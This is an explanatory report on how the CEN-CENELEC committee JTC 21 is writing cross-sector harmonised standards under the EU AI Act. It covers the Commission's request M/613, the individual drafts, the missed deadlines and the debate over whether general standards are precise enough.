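# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's case for cross-sector standards under the EU AI Act

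## What is JTC 21, and what did the Commission ask it to write?

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee that writes technical standards on artificial intelligence. Its largest task is to write standards that companies can use to show that their high-risk AI systems meet the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the Commission, the committee's parent bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (the equivalent for electrical engineering), founded it that June. The committee chose to write mainly horizontal standards, which apply to AI systems in any sector, and to leave sector-specific detail to other committees. The Commission, which requested the standards, set conditions that partly shaped this design.

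Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs JTC 21's secretariat. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) gives the committee two jobs: producing standards that primarily support EU law and policy, and advising other CEN and CENELEC committees whose fields AI affects. Its voting members are national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026), each may send up to three delegates, while the Commission and various partner organisations observe without a vote. Working groups of individual experts draft the standards. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but under CEN's rules the experts "act in a personal capacity". By September 2025 organisations from more than 20 countries were taking part, as the secretariat reported in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a slide deck for national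 governments.

The Commission has no vote, but its officials attend plenary and working group meetings as "European Counsellors". They check whether the texts fit the Act but do not draft them. According to the secretariat's slides, the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of the Act, also makes continuous assessments. Outsiders see much less of the process. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the work more open.

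### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The request now in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), usually called M/613. CEN and CENELEC may decline such a request. If they accept, a working group prepares a draft and the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. The working group then revises the text, and the national members vote on it. Danish Standards' *How does a committee work?* describes this vote as a yes or no, with no further technical comments. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard.

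At that point the standard still has no special legal standing. The Commission must first assess whether the text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, which creates the presumption of conformity that companies want. If a provider follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that its AI system meets those requirements, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be cited. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

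Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Each standard therefore has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and must disclose any gaps. Under M/613, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. So if a general standard sent the maker of a medical device to a medical standard for all the substance on some point, the general standard would provide no presumption on that point.

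### Which systems have to comply

An AI system can become high-risk under the Act by two routes. The first is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Recruitment is on the list, so software that ranks job applicants will normally be high-risk. The second is Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that looks for tumours in scans is an example, if it needs such an assessment as a medical device.

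Neither group has to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

Once the rules apply, the recruitment tool and the scan reader must meet the same core requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission organised its request, M/613, around those articles, and none of the ten areas in the request's Annex I is a sector.

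| Area of the request | Article of the AI Act | What the article deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | The data for training, validating and testing the system |
| Record-keeping | 12 | Automatic logs of events |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for the organisations that use the system |
| Human oversight | 14 | People's ability to monitor the system and intervene |
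| Accuracy | 15(3) | Declaring accuracy levels and metrics |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Resilience to attacks |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's own procedures, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Checks by the provider itself or by an outside body |

The Commission did not give Article 11, on technical documentation, a separate area, but told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity applies to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which ends at Article 15, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections, so the legislators seem to have assumed that standards for Article 17 could provide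 one too.

### From the 2022 draft to M/613

The European Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* in December 2022, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act. The draft already contained the ten areas, with a deadline of 31 January 2025. The Commission adopted the request, as M/593, on 22 May 2023 and moved the deadline to 30 April 2025. In both versions, the Commission asked for "European standards" in support of EU policy on AI, because harmonised standards require an adopted law. It expected to revise the request once the Act was adopted.

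That left CEN and CENELEC 23 months, although the committee's business plan had put the normal time for a European standard at three to five years. In September 2024 they reported significant delays to the Commission. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), from January, kept the list of areas, replaced the detailed requirements and proposed a new deadline of 31 August 2025. In April CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work would probably run into 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission might consider "alternative solutions" if the standards came late, according to a second article by Kroet (2025). The Commission still kept the August deadline when it adopted M/613 on 23 June 2025, with ten weeks left.

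The secretariat's slides of September 2025 put the new deadline at August 2026, a year after the one in M/613. Neither the Commission nor CEN-CENELEC appears to have published a correction. The high-risk rules were then due to start applying in August 2026, and the slides list that event two lines below the deadline, so the secretariat may have made a mistake or may have been describing a working target. The text of the decision is the better authority. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, also gives August 2025 and records that CEN and CENELEC missed it. At the time of that update, every requested standard except the one on quality management was still in development. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027.

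M/613 repealed M/593, although some catalogues, such as iTeh's *M/613*, list it as an amendment. The scope and the ten areas stayed the same, but the deliverables became harmonised standards, and progress reports were due every three months instead of every six. The larger change was in Annex II, which sets out what the standards must contain. The Commission had described most areas in its own words in the 2022 draft, but in M/613 it mostly tells CEN and CENELEC to cover "all elements" of the relevant article. This ties the standards more closely to the Act but gives less guidance on how to meet it. The Commission also warned against building on ISO and IEC standards unless they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

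### What the request required on sectors

The 2022 draft is the more explicit of the two documents about what "horizontal" means. In a footnote, the Commission defined horizontal specifications as those that apply to all the AI applications it had classed as high-risk. It defined vertical specifications as those for particular systems or sectors, in light of their intended purpose (the use for which the provider designs and describes the system) or context of use. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to take specific account of the risks common to high-risk systems. It also described the standards as having a "general horizontal nature", with vertical specifications as an exception where particular risks made them necessary.

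The corresponding passage of M/613 begins "Notwithstanding the horizontal nature of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689". "Horizontal" now describes the Act, and M/613 nowhere states that the standards must be horizontal. The standards "may" contain specifications for certain sectors, which M/613 calls "vertical specifications". A separate sentence permits specifications for individual use cases, but only for those in point 1 of Annex III, which covers biometrics. A standard for recruitment software would therefore have to rely on the broader permission for sectors. These sentences allow JTC 21 to write specifications for sectors but do not require it to.

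The Commission concedes that standards cannot always consider each specific intended purpose, but requires them to "cover at the minimum a range of technical solutions and options". The manufacturer is to assess these options and implement the ones that suit its system. For human oversight, the range might include a stop function, a display of the system's confidence and a second person's review, and the makers of the recruitment tool and of the scan reader would choose differently among them. In 2022 this was a footnote about what specifications "should" do, but M/613 moves it into the main text as a "shall". The requirement for guidance on how to choose is weaker, since the standards shall only "possibly" include it. This is a weak point, because standards that list options without a method for choosing among them leave the hardest decision to the provider.

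The Commission went further on accuracy. Section 2.6 of Annex II defines the term as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, welcomed the same definition in M/593 and used cancer diagnosis to show why it matters. If ten people in a thousand have a tumour, a system that clears all thousand is right 99% of the time but misses every patient. For that task, the rate of missed cases is far more useful to a doctor than the share of correct answers, and a recruitment tool would need different measures. Section 2.6 therefore requires the standards to establish, "where justified", metrics and tools "specific to certain AI systems in consideration of their intended purpose". This is the only place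 in M/613 where the Commission requires the standards to be specific instead of just permitting it, though JTC 21 can still argue about what is justified.

The Commission meant to treat human oversight the same way. The general part of Annex II refers to "specific requirements for vertical specifications" in Sections 2.5 and 2.6, but Section 2.5, on oversight, contains none and only requires CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 14 in full. The reference is almost certainly left over from the 2022 draft, in which Section 2.5 called for oversight measures specific to certain systems where justified and required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on a remote biometric identification. By January 2025 the Commission had cut both passages but kept the reference. Article 14 of the final Act contains a version of the two-person check, but the request no longer includes the broader instruction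 to tailor oversight to a system's purpose.

The Commission set the horizontal frame. It divided the work by legal requirement and accepted in advance that standards could offer a range of options instead of rules for each use. It also required consistency with existing sector standards, which assumes that other committees would keep writing them. But it did not order JTC 21 to write only general standards, and on accuracy it pushed for more specific ones. It let the committee decide how many vertical specifications to write, and for whom, so the committee needs its own reasons for writing few. JTC 21 was already leaning toward general standards in its business plan of March 2022, nine months before the first draft request. The plan calls AI both "a horizontal issue" and "context-bound and domain-specific", and proposes to deal with the second point by giving other committees guidance. The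 committee was already in talks with the Commission by then, so it is hard to say which of them thought of the arrangement first.

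## Which standards did JTC 21 plan, and how can one standard serve every sector?

JTC 21 built its programme around five "foundational" standards, on risk management, quality management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The secretariat adds narrower standards on datasets, bias and computer vision in its slides for the Council of the EU. None of these standards covers only a single sector. By December 2026 the committee appears to have finished only one, EN 18286 on quality management.

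CEN and CENELEC keep ongoing projects confidential, so outsiders depend on catalogue entries, sample pages and a newsletter. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run the newsletter for JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The task group reviews the newsletter, but its contents are not the committee's official position.

### What each standard covers

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, sets out a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, covers five of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Part 1 deals with logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 with accuracy and robustness. For a recruitment tool, Part 1 would cover what the recruiter can learn about the tool and how to overrule it. Part 2 would cover how well the tool ranks people and how it handles faulty input.

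ISO/IEC 24970, which the global standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing in parallel with JTC 21, also covers logging. It describes common logging functions and a model for the information a system should record. ETUC expects it to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission approves (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026).

Two drafts deal with data. Under prEN 18284, a provider must manage how it designs, collects and prepares its datasets, and measure whether they are representative, relevant, complete and correct. prEN 18283 covers bias that neither the provider nor the deployer (the organisation using the system) intends, whether it comes from the data or from design choices in the algorithm.

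Under prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, the provider will need organisational and technical measures over the system's life, including ways to prevent and detect attacks on weaknesses specific to AI. This scope comes from the draft's entry in a Lithuanian catalogue, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The conformity assessment framework will cover the checks that Article 43 requires before a system goes on the market.

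| Standard | Areas of the request | Written by | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Quality management | JTC 21 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Risk management | JTC 21 | Enquiry opened May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, trustworthiness, Part 1 | Record-keeping, transparency, human oversight | JTC 21 | Submitted to enquiry May 2026 |
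| prEN 18229-2, trustworthiness, Part 2 | Accuracy, robustness | JTC 21 | About to go to the Commission for review, February 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | JTC 21 | Enquiry from May to July 2026 |
| prEN 18283, bias | Mainly data governance and quality | JTC 21 | Drafting; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Data governance and quality | JTC 21 | Drafting; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
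| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Record-keeping | ISO/IEC, in parallel with JTC 21 | Enquiry closed February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment framework | Conformity assessment | JTC 21 | Drafting in December 2025 |

Enquiry on the risk draft opened on 10 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026), but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a bilingual version open for comment in Germany until 11 November. Catalogue dates are only rough forecasts, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives May 2027 for Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, three months after the Commission's request expires.

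A late Part 1 would also delay the risk standard, prEN 18228. Its draft cites some of Part 1's content as requirements, so a provider cannot fully apply prEN 18228 without Part 1. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter reported that one of JTC 21's groups expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the drafts, and had agreed to check how provisions in one project connect to another.

The committee is preparing a technical report, TR 18347, to help companies understand how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity.

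### Why JTC 21 wrote the risk and trustworthiness standards itself

JTC 21 normally preferred to use international work. An August 2024 dashboard of its projects, annexed to ETUC's September 2024 newsletter, says this was to limit divergence from ISO and IEC and to deliver faster. But the committee declined to develop the risk and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC "due to the specificities of the European context", a phrase the newsletter doesn't explain.

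JTC 21 had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the guide helps organisations manage AI-related risk and can be customised to any organisation. The European draft, by contrast, is explicitly not for managing risks that organisations face. If a recruitment tool discriminates, the company selling it may lose customers or end up in court, but the Act addresses the harm to the applicant, who loses a fair chance at the job. The draft also contains binding requirements, which the guide does not.

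Joint work would also have created a practical difficulty. When JTC 21 considered moving its project on AI-enhanced nudging to joint development, the project would have needed a new proposal "to remove European references", according to the dashboard. Removing such references would be much harder for a standard that has to match particular articles of an EU law than for the nudging standard, which was not part of the Commission's request.

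The same issue came up in quality management. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, had been available since December 2023, but in May 2024 the AI Office indicated that it did not fully fit the final Act. Adam Leon Smith, project editor of the European quality management standard, describes this in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that an EU standard may not let providers make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. JTC 21 is still adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but does not intend it to provide a presumption of conformity.

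### Missed deadlines and the attempt to speed up

The committee expected to be late almost from the start. In slides from February 2024, its leaders asked how to write good standards in only two years and proposed borrowing from ISO, IEC and others. But the slides, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), still gave 2026 as the publication year for the risk and trustworthiness standards the committee was writing itself, when the Commission's deadline was April 2025.

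In April 2025 ETUC warned of delays in its newsletter and expected the drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The quality management draft entered consultation on 30 October. The drafts on risk and cybersecurity, and Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, followed only in May 2026.

According to the secretariat's September 2025 slides, the standards were delayed because they were technically difficult and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, since a committee can have many participants but few experienced drafters. Broad participation also created a lot of work. For the risk draft alone, the working group had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled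 comments. It had already set aside a planned catalogue of risks to save time.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, adopted what they called exceptional measures. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Skipping the vote could save months, but companies might have to use a first edition with flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

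The boards wanted the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The committee soon fell behind schedule again. It had planned to open enquiry on Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework on 23 January 2026, but submitted the draft four months later. Some of the delay came from the checks that the Commission now carries out before each enquiry. In late 2025 the Commission found enough problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters undertook a comprehensive rewrite. Early checks take time, but they should make it less likely that JTC 21 finishes a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite.

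### EN 18286, the first finished standard

EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation and procedures. "Quality" in its title has the unusual meaning of compliance with everything the AI Act requires of providers. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the final scope, which is aimed mainly at providers of high-risk systems and "is not specific to any particular sector". The scope in the October 2025 draft did not include that phrase, although the draft's introduction already described the requirements as applying to a broad range of AI systems.

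The contents of that draft show that a provider must first identify the legal requirements that apply to its system and set out a strategy for meeting them. Management must assign responsibilities and make sure that staff are competent. The provider then needs procedures for managing risks and data, and for designing and testing the system. After the sale, it must control changes, monitor the system in use, report serious incidents and correct failures to comply. It also has to manage its suppliers and review whether the whole arrangement works.

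A company that already has a quality system does not need a second one. The draft gives the example of medical device makers, who commonly follow their sector's standard, ISO 13485, and can add the AI requirements to their existing processes. The maker of a recruitment tool may have no sector standard to start from, but it can use annexes that match the draft's clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001.

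The draft failed its enquiry vote, which closed in January 2026. Too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too little of the population under the weighted voting rules. National members and others sent 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss them. Because the vote failed, the shortcut agreed in October was unavailable, so the revised text went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, about 21 months after approving the project, which is quick for them.

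According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October. The legal benefit depends on the standard's Annex Z, labelled Annex ZA in this case. Smith, writing about the draft, described that benefit as a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* also singles out that article.

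CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but it does so only by requiring providers to have procedures for meeting their duties in these areas. Good procedures do not prove that a particular tumour detector is accurate or secure. The provider must still show compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and the standards for those articles are unfinished.

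### How the same requirements produce different answers

The risk draft is the clearest example of how JTC 21 means a general standard to work. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) fixes a sequence of steps and the records that the provider must keep. The provider supplies the content, starting from the system's intended purpose. Two imaginary companies might work through the steps like this:

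| Step | Tumour detector | Recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended purpose | Mark suspicious areas on scans for a radiologist | Rank applicants for a recruiter |
| Consider foreseeable misuse | The radiologist stops looking at scans that the system clears | The recruiter rejects everyone below a certain rank unread |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | A limit on the share of tumours missed | A limit on unexplained differences between groups |
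| Identify hazards and possible harm | A missed tumour leads to late treatment | Lower scores for one group lead to discrimination |
| Reduce the risk and test the result | Send uncertain scans to a second reader | Remove a misleading input and review a sample of rejections |

For each hazard, the provider estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and compares the result with its criteria. After reducing the risks, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first risk by risk and then for the system as a whole. It keeps the evidence in a risk management file and revisits the analysis as it learns from the system's use.

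Much of this comes from product safety. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. This is some evidence that the method can work across sectors, at least for physical harm. It is harder to apply to fundamental rights, because protection varies between rights and countries and there is less experience in setting limits on interference with them. The draft covers fundamental rights in a separate annex.

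The draft leaves providers considerable freedom because it requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two makers of tumour detectors could therefore set different limits on missed tumours. Both must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so neither could easily defend a limit that allows far more missed tumours than good detectors produce. One of the main disputes about JTC 21's approach is whether such requirements are precise enough.

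Accuracy, which Part 2 of the trustworthiness framework will cover, raises the same issue. Suppose a clause obliges every provider to choose a metric, justify it, measure it and declare the result. A company tests its tumour detector on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show tumours. The detector finds 95 of them and raises 90 false alarms on the 900 healthy scans. It is right 905 times, so its overall accuracy is 90.5%, compared with 90% for a system that always answered "no tumour".

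Shrishak pointed out this problem. The share of tumours found clearly separates the two systems, at 95% against zero, and the company could easily justify choosing that measure. It would probably need to declare false alarms as well. Almost half of the detector's 185 alarms are wrong, which matters to the clinic that has to follow them up and to the patients waiting for the answer.

A hiring filter might shortlist 150 of 500 applicants in one group and 100 of 500 in another, giving selection rates of 30% and 20%. Here the share of correct answers is hard even to define, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Comparing selection rates reveals a gap that the company has to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the filter picks suitable people or whether the groups had equally strong applications. The company might therefore also have experts assess a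 sample of applications and report what share of the well-qualified people in each group the filter shortlisted.

Both companies followed the same clause but ended up with different metrics, because the clause does not specify which metric to use. It also does not specify whether missing five tumours in a hundred is acceptable in a hospital.

JTC 21 plans to give more specific help on metrics for each type of technology. prEN 18281 covers how to evaluate computer vision systems, and ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for systems that process language. Both include guidance on selecting evaluation methods and interpreting the results, which was optional under the Commission's request. Two companion documents, prEN 18288 and ISO/IEC TR 23281, classify the tasks that these systems perform.

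These standards are narrower than the others but are not specific to one sector. The computer vision standard could apply to a tumour detector and to a camera that watches for people near a dangerous machine. The language standard could apply to software that reads CVs and to software that summarises medical records. The methods of measurement may be similar within each pair, but the consequences of an error differ, and the provider still has to work them out from the system's intended purpose.

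## Why did JTC 21 want standards that apply across sectors, and do its reasons hold?

JTC 21 chose to write standards that apply across sectors rather than separate ones for products such as tumour detectors and recruitment tools. Its public explanation consists of a few lines in its 2022 business plan and some slides from 2022 and 2024. These give good reasons for common terms, methods and tests, but weaker reasons for leaving each provider to choose its own metrics and limits, especially for uses such as hiring, where no sector committee seems likely to add the detail.

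JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or list of experts, so outsiders cannot see which alternatives it considered. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. The complaint was against the European Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. The Commission replied that its digital department does not receive the agendas and minutes directly, although its officials attend the meetings. The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced a call for more openness, which encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make standards bodies more transparent and included a series of suggestions.

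### What the committee said between 2022 and 2024

CEN-CENELEC's March 2022 business plan called AI both horizontal and dependent on its context. It listed needs that AI creates across markets, including consumer safety and common terminology, but did not explain how general standards should deal with differences in context.

The committee's vice-chair explained the case for cross-sector standards more fully in an October 2022 talk for a European network of workplace safety experts, *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (Bezombes, 2022). The talk used the example of explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produced a result. The concept is the same in every domain, but the level of explanation needed varies. A radiologist might need to see which part of a scan the system flagged, while a recruiter might need to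 know which qualification lowered a score. On this view, JTC 21 would define explainability and each sector would decide how much of it to require.

The same slides quote Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner: "A cross-cutting technology can only be effectively regulated by horizontal rules". Breton wanted such rules to solve common challenges. JTC 21's leaders used the quotation again in February 2024. Both times they put it on the slide about the Commission's request, so they may have been presenting the Commission's reasoning as much as their own.

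In those 2024 slides, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 said that horizontal standards "set the foundations" for putting the Act's requirements into practice, and that they set terminology, concepts, requirements and methodologies. This seems to be a larger role than Bezombes gave them in 2022. Bezombes's general level consisted of terms, a risk management framework and frameworks of technical requirements for AI components, while technical requirements for whole AI systems and the schemes for checking conformity were listed under "vertical specificities". The slides are terse, though, and the wording may have changed more than the plan did.

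### The same law and the same technical problems

One argument for cross-sector standards is that Articles 9 to 15 of the Act have the same wording for every high-risk system, so one standard can serve every provider. Separate standards for hiring and medicine would each have to cover the same article again. JTC 21's 2024 slides imply this argument but do not state it.

The same words can require different things of different systems, however. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks and context of use. All providers must work out what is appropriate and justify it. Amirifar and Collot, two members of CEN and CENELEC's staff, point out in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that the Act requires a risk management system but does not define the methods. A general standard can set out a method for all providers,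 even if the answers it leads to will differ.

Breton's argument also depends on AI raising the same technical problems wherever people use it. To a large extent it does. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list features that make AI hard to standardise, including random variation in how systems behave and their dependence on data, neither of which is specific to one sector. A tumour detector trained on images from one hospital's scanners may do worse on another's, and a recruitment tool trained on one employer's past hires may misjudge people who apply to a different one. Both providers need to test their systems on data from the new setting. Some attacks also work in both cases, because a person who can tamper with training data can corrupt either system.

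Breton said that *only* horizontal rules could work, but the EU has not followed that consistently, since the Act leaves AI in cars and aircraft largely to those sectors' own laws. He was also talking about regulation rather than standards. A law can cover every sector while its supporting standards differ between sectors, so the quotation is a better argument for the AI Act than for JTC 21's programme.

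### Shared terms

JTC 21 has stated its concern about terminology more clearly than any of its other reasons. The business plan warned that standards from different organisations might not match because they do not all use the same basic terms and concepts. Bezombes already saw this happening. Separate bodies were writing standards for aircraft and for cars, others were working on AI in general, and standards were multiplying "without terminology and concepts alignment".

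A company that sells the same image recognition component to a car maker and a hospital might have to test and document it twice if the two sectors defined robustness differently. A shared definition could let the company reuse at least some of the evidence.

This is a good reason for a common vocabulary, but JTC 21 had already adopted one by February 2024, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology. Sector committees could have used its definitions and still written all the requirements themselves. To justify general requirements, JTC 21 also needs to show that committees can agree on definitions and still demand incompatible tests. That is plausible, but the public documents give no example.

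The business plan also cites the advantage of a single standard over 34 conflicting national ones. That supports European standards whether they are general or sectoral, because a European standard for recruitment software would also replace national ones.

### Uses with no committee of their own

The strongest argument for general standards may be that some high-risk uses of AI seem to have no sector committee to write standards for them. JTC 21 does not make this argument in its public documents, but it can be inferred from the business plan, which names 19 bodies whose work might involve AI, in fields such as medical equipment, railways, road vehicles and smart energy. None of them deals with recruitment, credit scoring or school admissions, although the Act treats AI in all three as high-risk. If JTC 21 wrote only the common vocabulary and left the requirements to sector committees, the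 makers of recruitment tools might have no harmonised standard to follow.

The plan says its list is incomplete, so a field missing from it may still have a committee. JTC 21 could also write a hiring standard itself, since the Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors. But it would need recruitment experts, and in February 2024 its leaders were still appealing for domain experts, giving health and energy as examples. A general standard at least gives every provider something to follow while such experts are scarce.

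This argument is strongest for the uses in Annex III. Medical device makers have long had their own committees and standards, so they need a general standard less.

### The Joint Research Centre's version

The fullest official statement of the idea comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, not JTC 21. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC policy brief, Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues say that standards should define horizontal requirements "to the extent possible". Drafters can add requirements for particular sectors, or for types of system such as computer vision, when necessary. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position.

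The brief is more useful than the slides because it goes through the ten areas of the request and considers what a general standard could achieve in each. For logging, it says that drafters probably cannot list everything that every system should record, but they can set a minimum, such as the time of each event, the software version and what the user did, and require the provider to plan what else to log. For cybersecurity, drafters can set specific security objectives and say how to verify them through testing, even if they cannot prescribe the same protective measures for every system.

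The authors expect the general standards for accuracy and human oversight to regulate how providers make their choices. For example, a provider would choose its own oversight measures, but the standard would set requirements for selecting them, putting them in place and testing whether they work. The authors also expect the standards to include guidance on applying general requirements in specific contexts, but the Commission later included such guidance in M/613 only as a possibility.

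### Are general requirements too vague to check?

If a standard lets providers choose the metric and the threshold, a provider could pick ones that make its product look good and still say it followed the standard. An inspector would have little to check the product against. The problem is greater for recruitment tools than for most medical devices, because under the Act providers of recruitment tools assess their own systems before sale, without an outside body.

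The JRC paper raises the same concern. It calls an excess of requirements "highly counterproductive", especially if they are too abstract or open, and notes that a document containing only guidance cannot provide a presumption of conformity. It proposes making providers prove that their choices are good ones. For accuracy, it wants general requirements to ensure that the metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate".

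A strong clause would go beyond telling the provider to select suitable metrics. It might require the provider to identify the harm that each kind of error can cause, choose a metric that captures that harm, set the limit before testing and explain why it rejected the alternatives. An inspector can check each of those steps without being a doctor or a recruiter.

A general clause could also help identify some bad evidence. Suppose the maker of a tumour detector promises that it will miss no more than 10% of tumours, and it misses 5 of the 100 tumours in a test. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the test is too small to support the promise. A rule requiring providers to report this uncertainty and run tests large enough to support the error limits they promise would work equally well for a recruitment tool.

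The reply is weaker on the limit itself. For tumour detection, an inspector can compare the provider's limit with the performance of radiologists and rival products. For hiring, the inspector has much less to compare it with, because the performance of rejected applicants is unknown. The uses that most need the general standard, because they have no sector committee, are therefore often the ones where requiring proof does least to establish what is good enough.

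Mélanie Gornet, who interviewed JTC 21 experts for the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, doubts that general standards can be precise enough. Gornet (2025) calls the broad scope of the EU's approach an obstacle to clear requirements and proposes refocusing the standards on particular use cases. Gornet also warns that the trustworthiness framework, now prEN 18229, could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, more than a year before Part 1 of the framework went to enquiry, so the warning is a prediction about the standard.

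Gornet also says that standards are vague because standards bodies keep their texts at a high level to avoid hard choices about values. If that is the main cause, narrower standards will not fix the problem by themselves. A committee writing a hiring standard would still have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and it might avoid the question too. A sector standard would still have one advantage if the committee did decide, because it would decide once, in a text that others could criticise, whereas under a general standard each company decides for itself in its own files.

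### Do general standards burden small firms?

A large company can pay specialists to work out what a general requirement means for its product, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. JTC 21 knew of this concern from the beginning. Its business plan records small firms' fears that AI standards would be "not actionable" and proposes developing criteria to make them usable.

The best available evidence on how companies see the standards comes from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. These include start-ups, larger companies and public bodies in fields such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and mobility. The first cross-sector finding it lists is "ambiguity and complexity in compliance". The paper also reports significant annual costs, technical difficulties and an imbalance of influence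 in the standards committees. Companies expected to have about six months to implement the standards but needed at least twelve.

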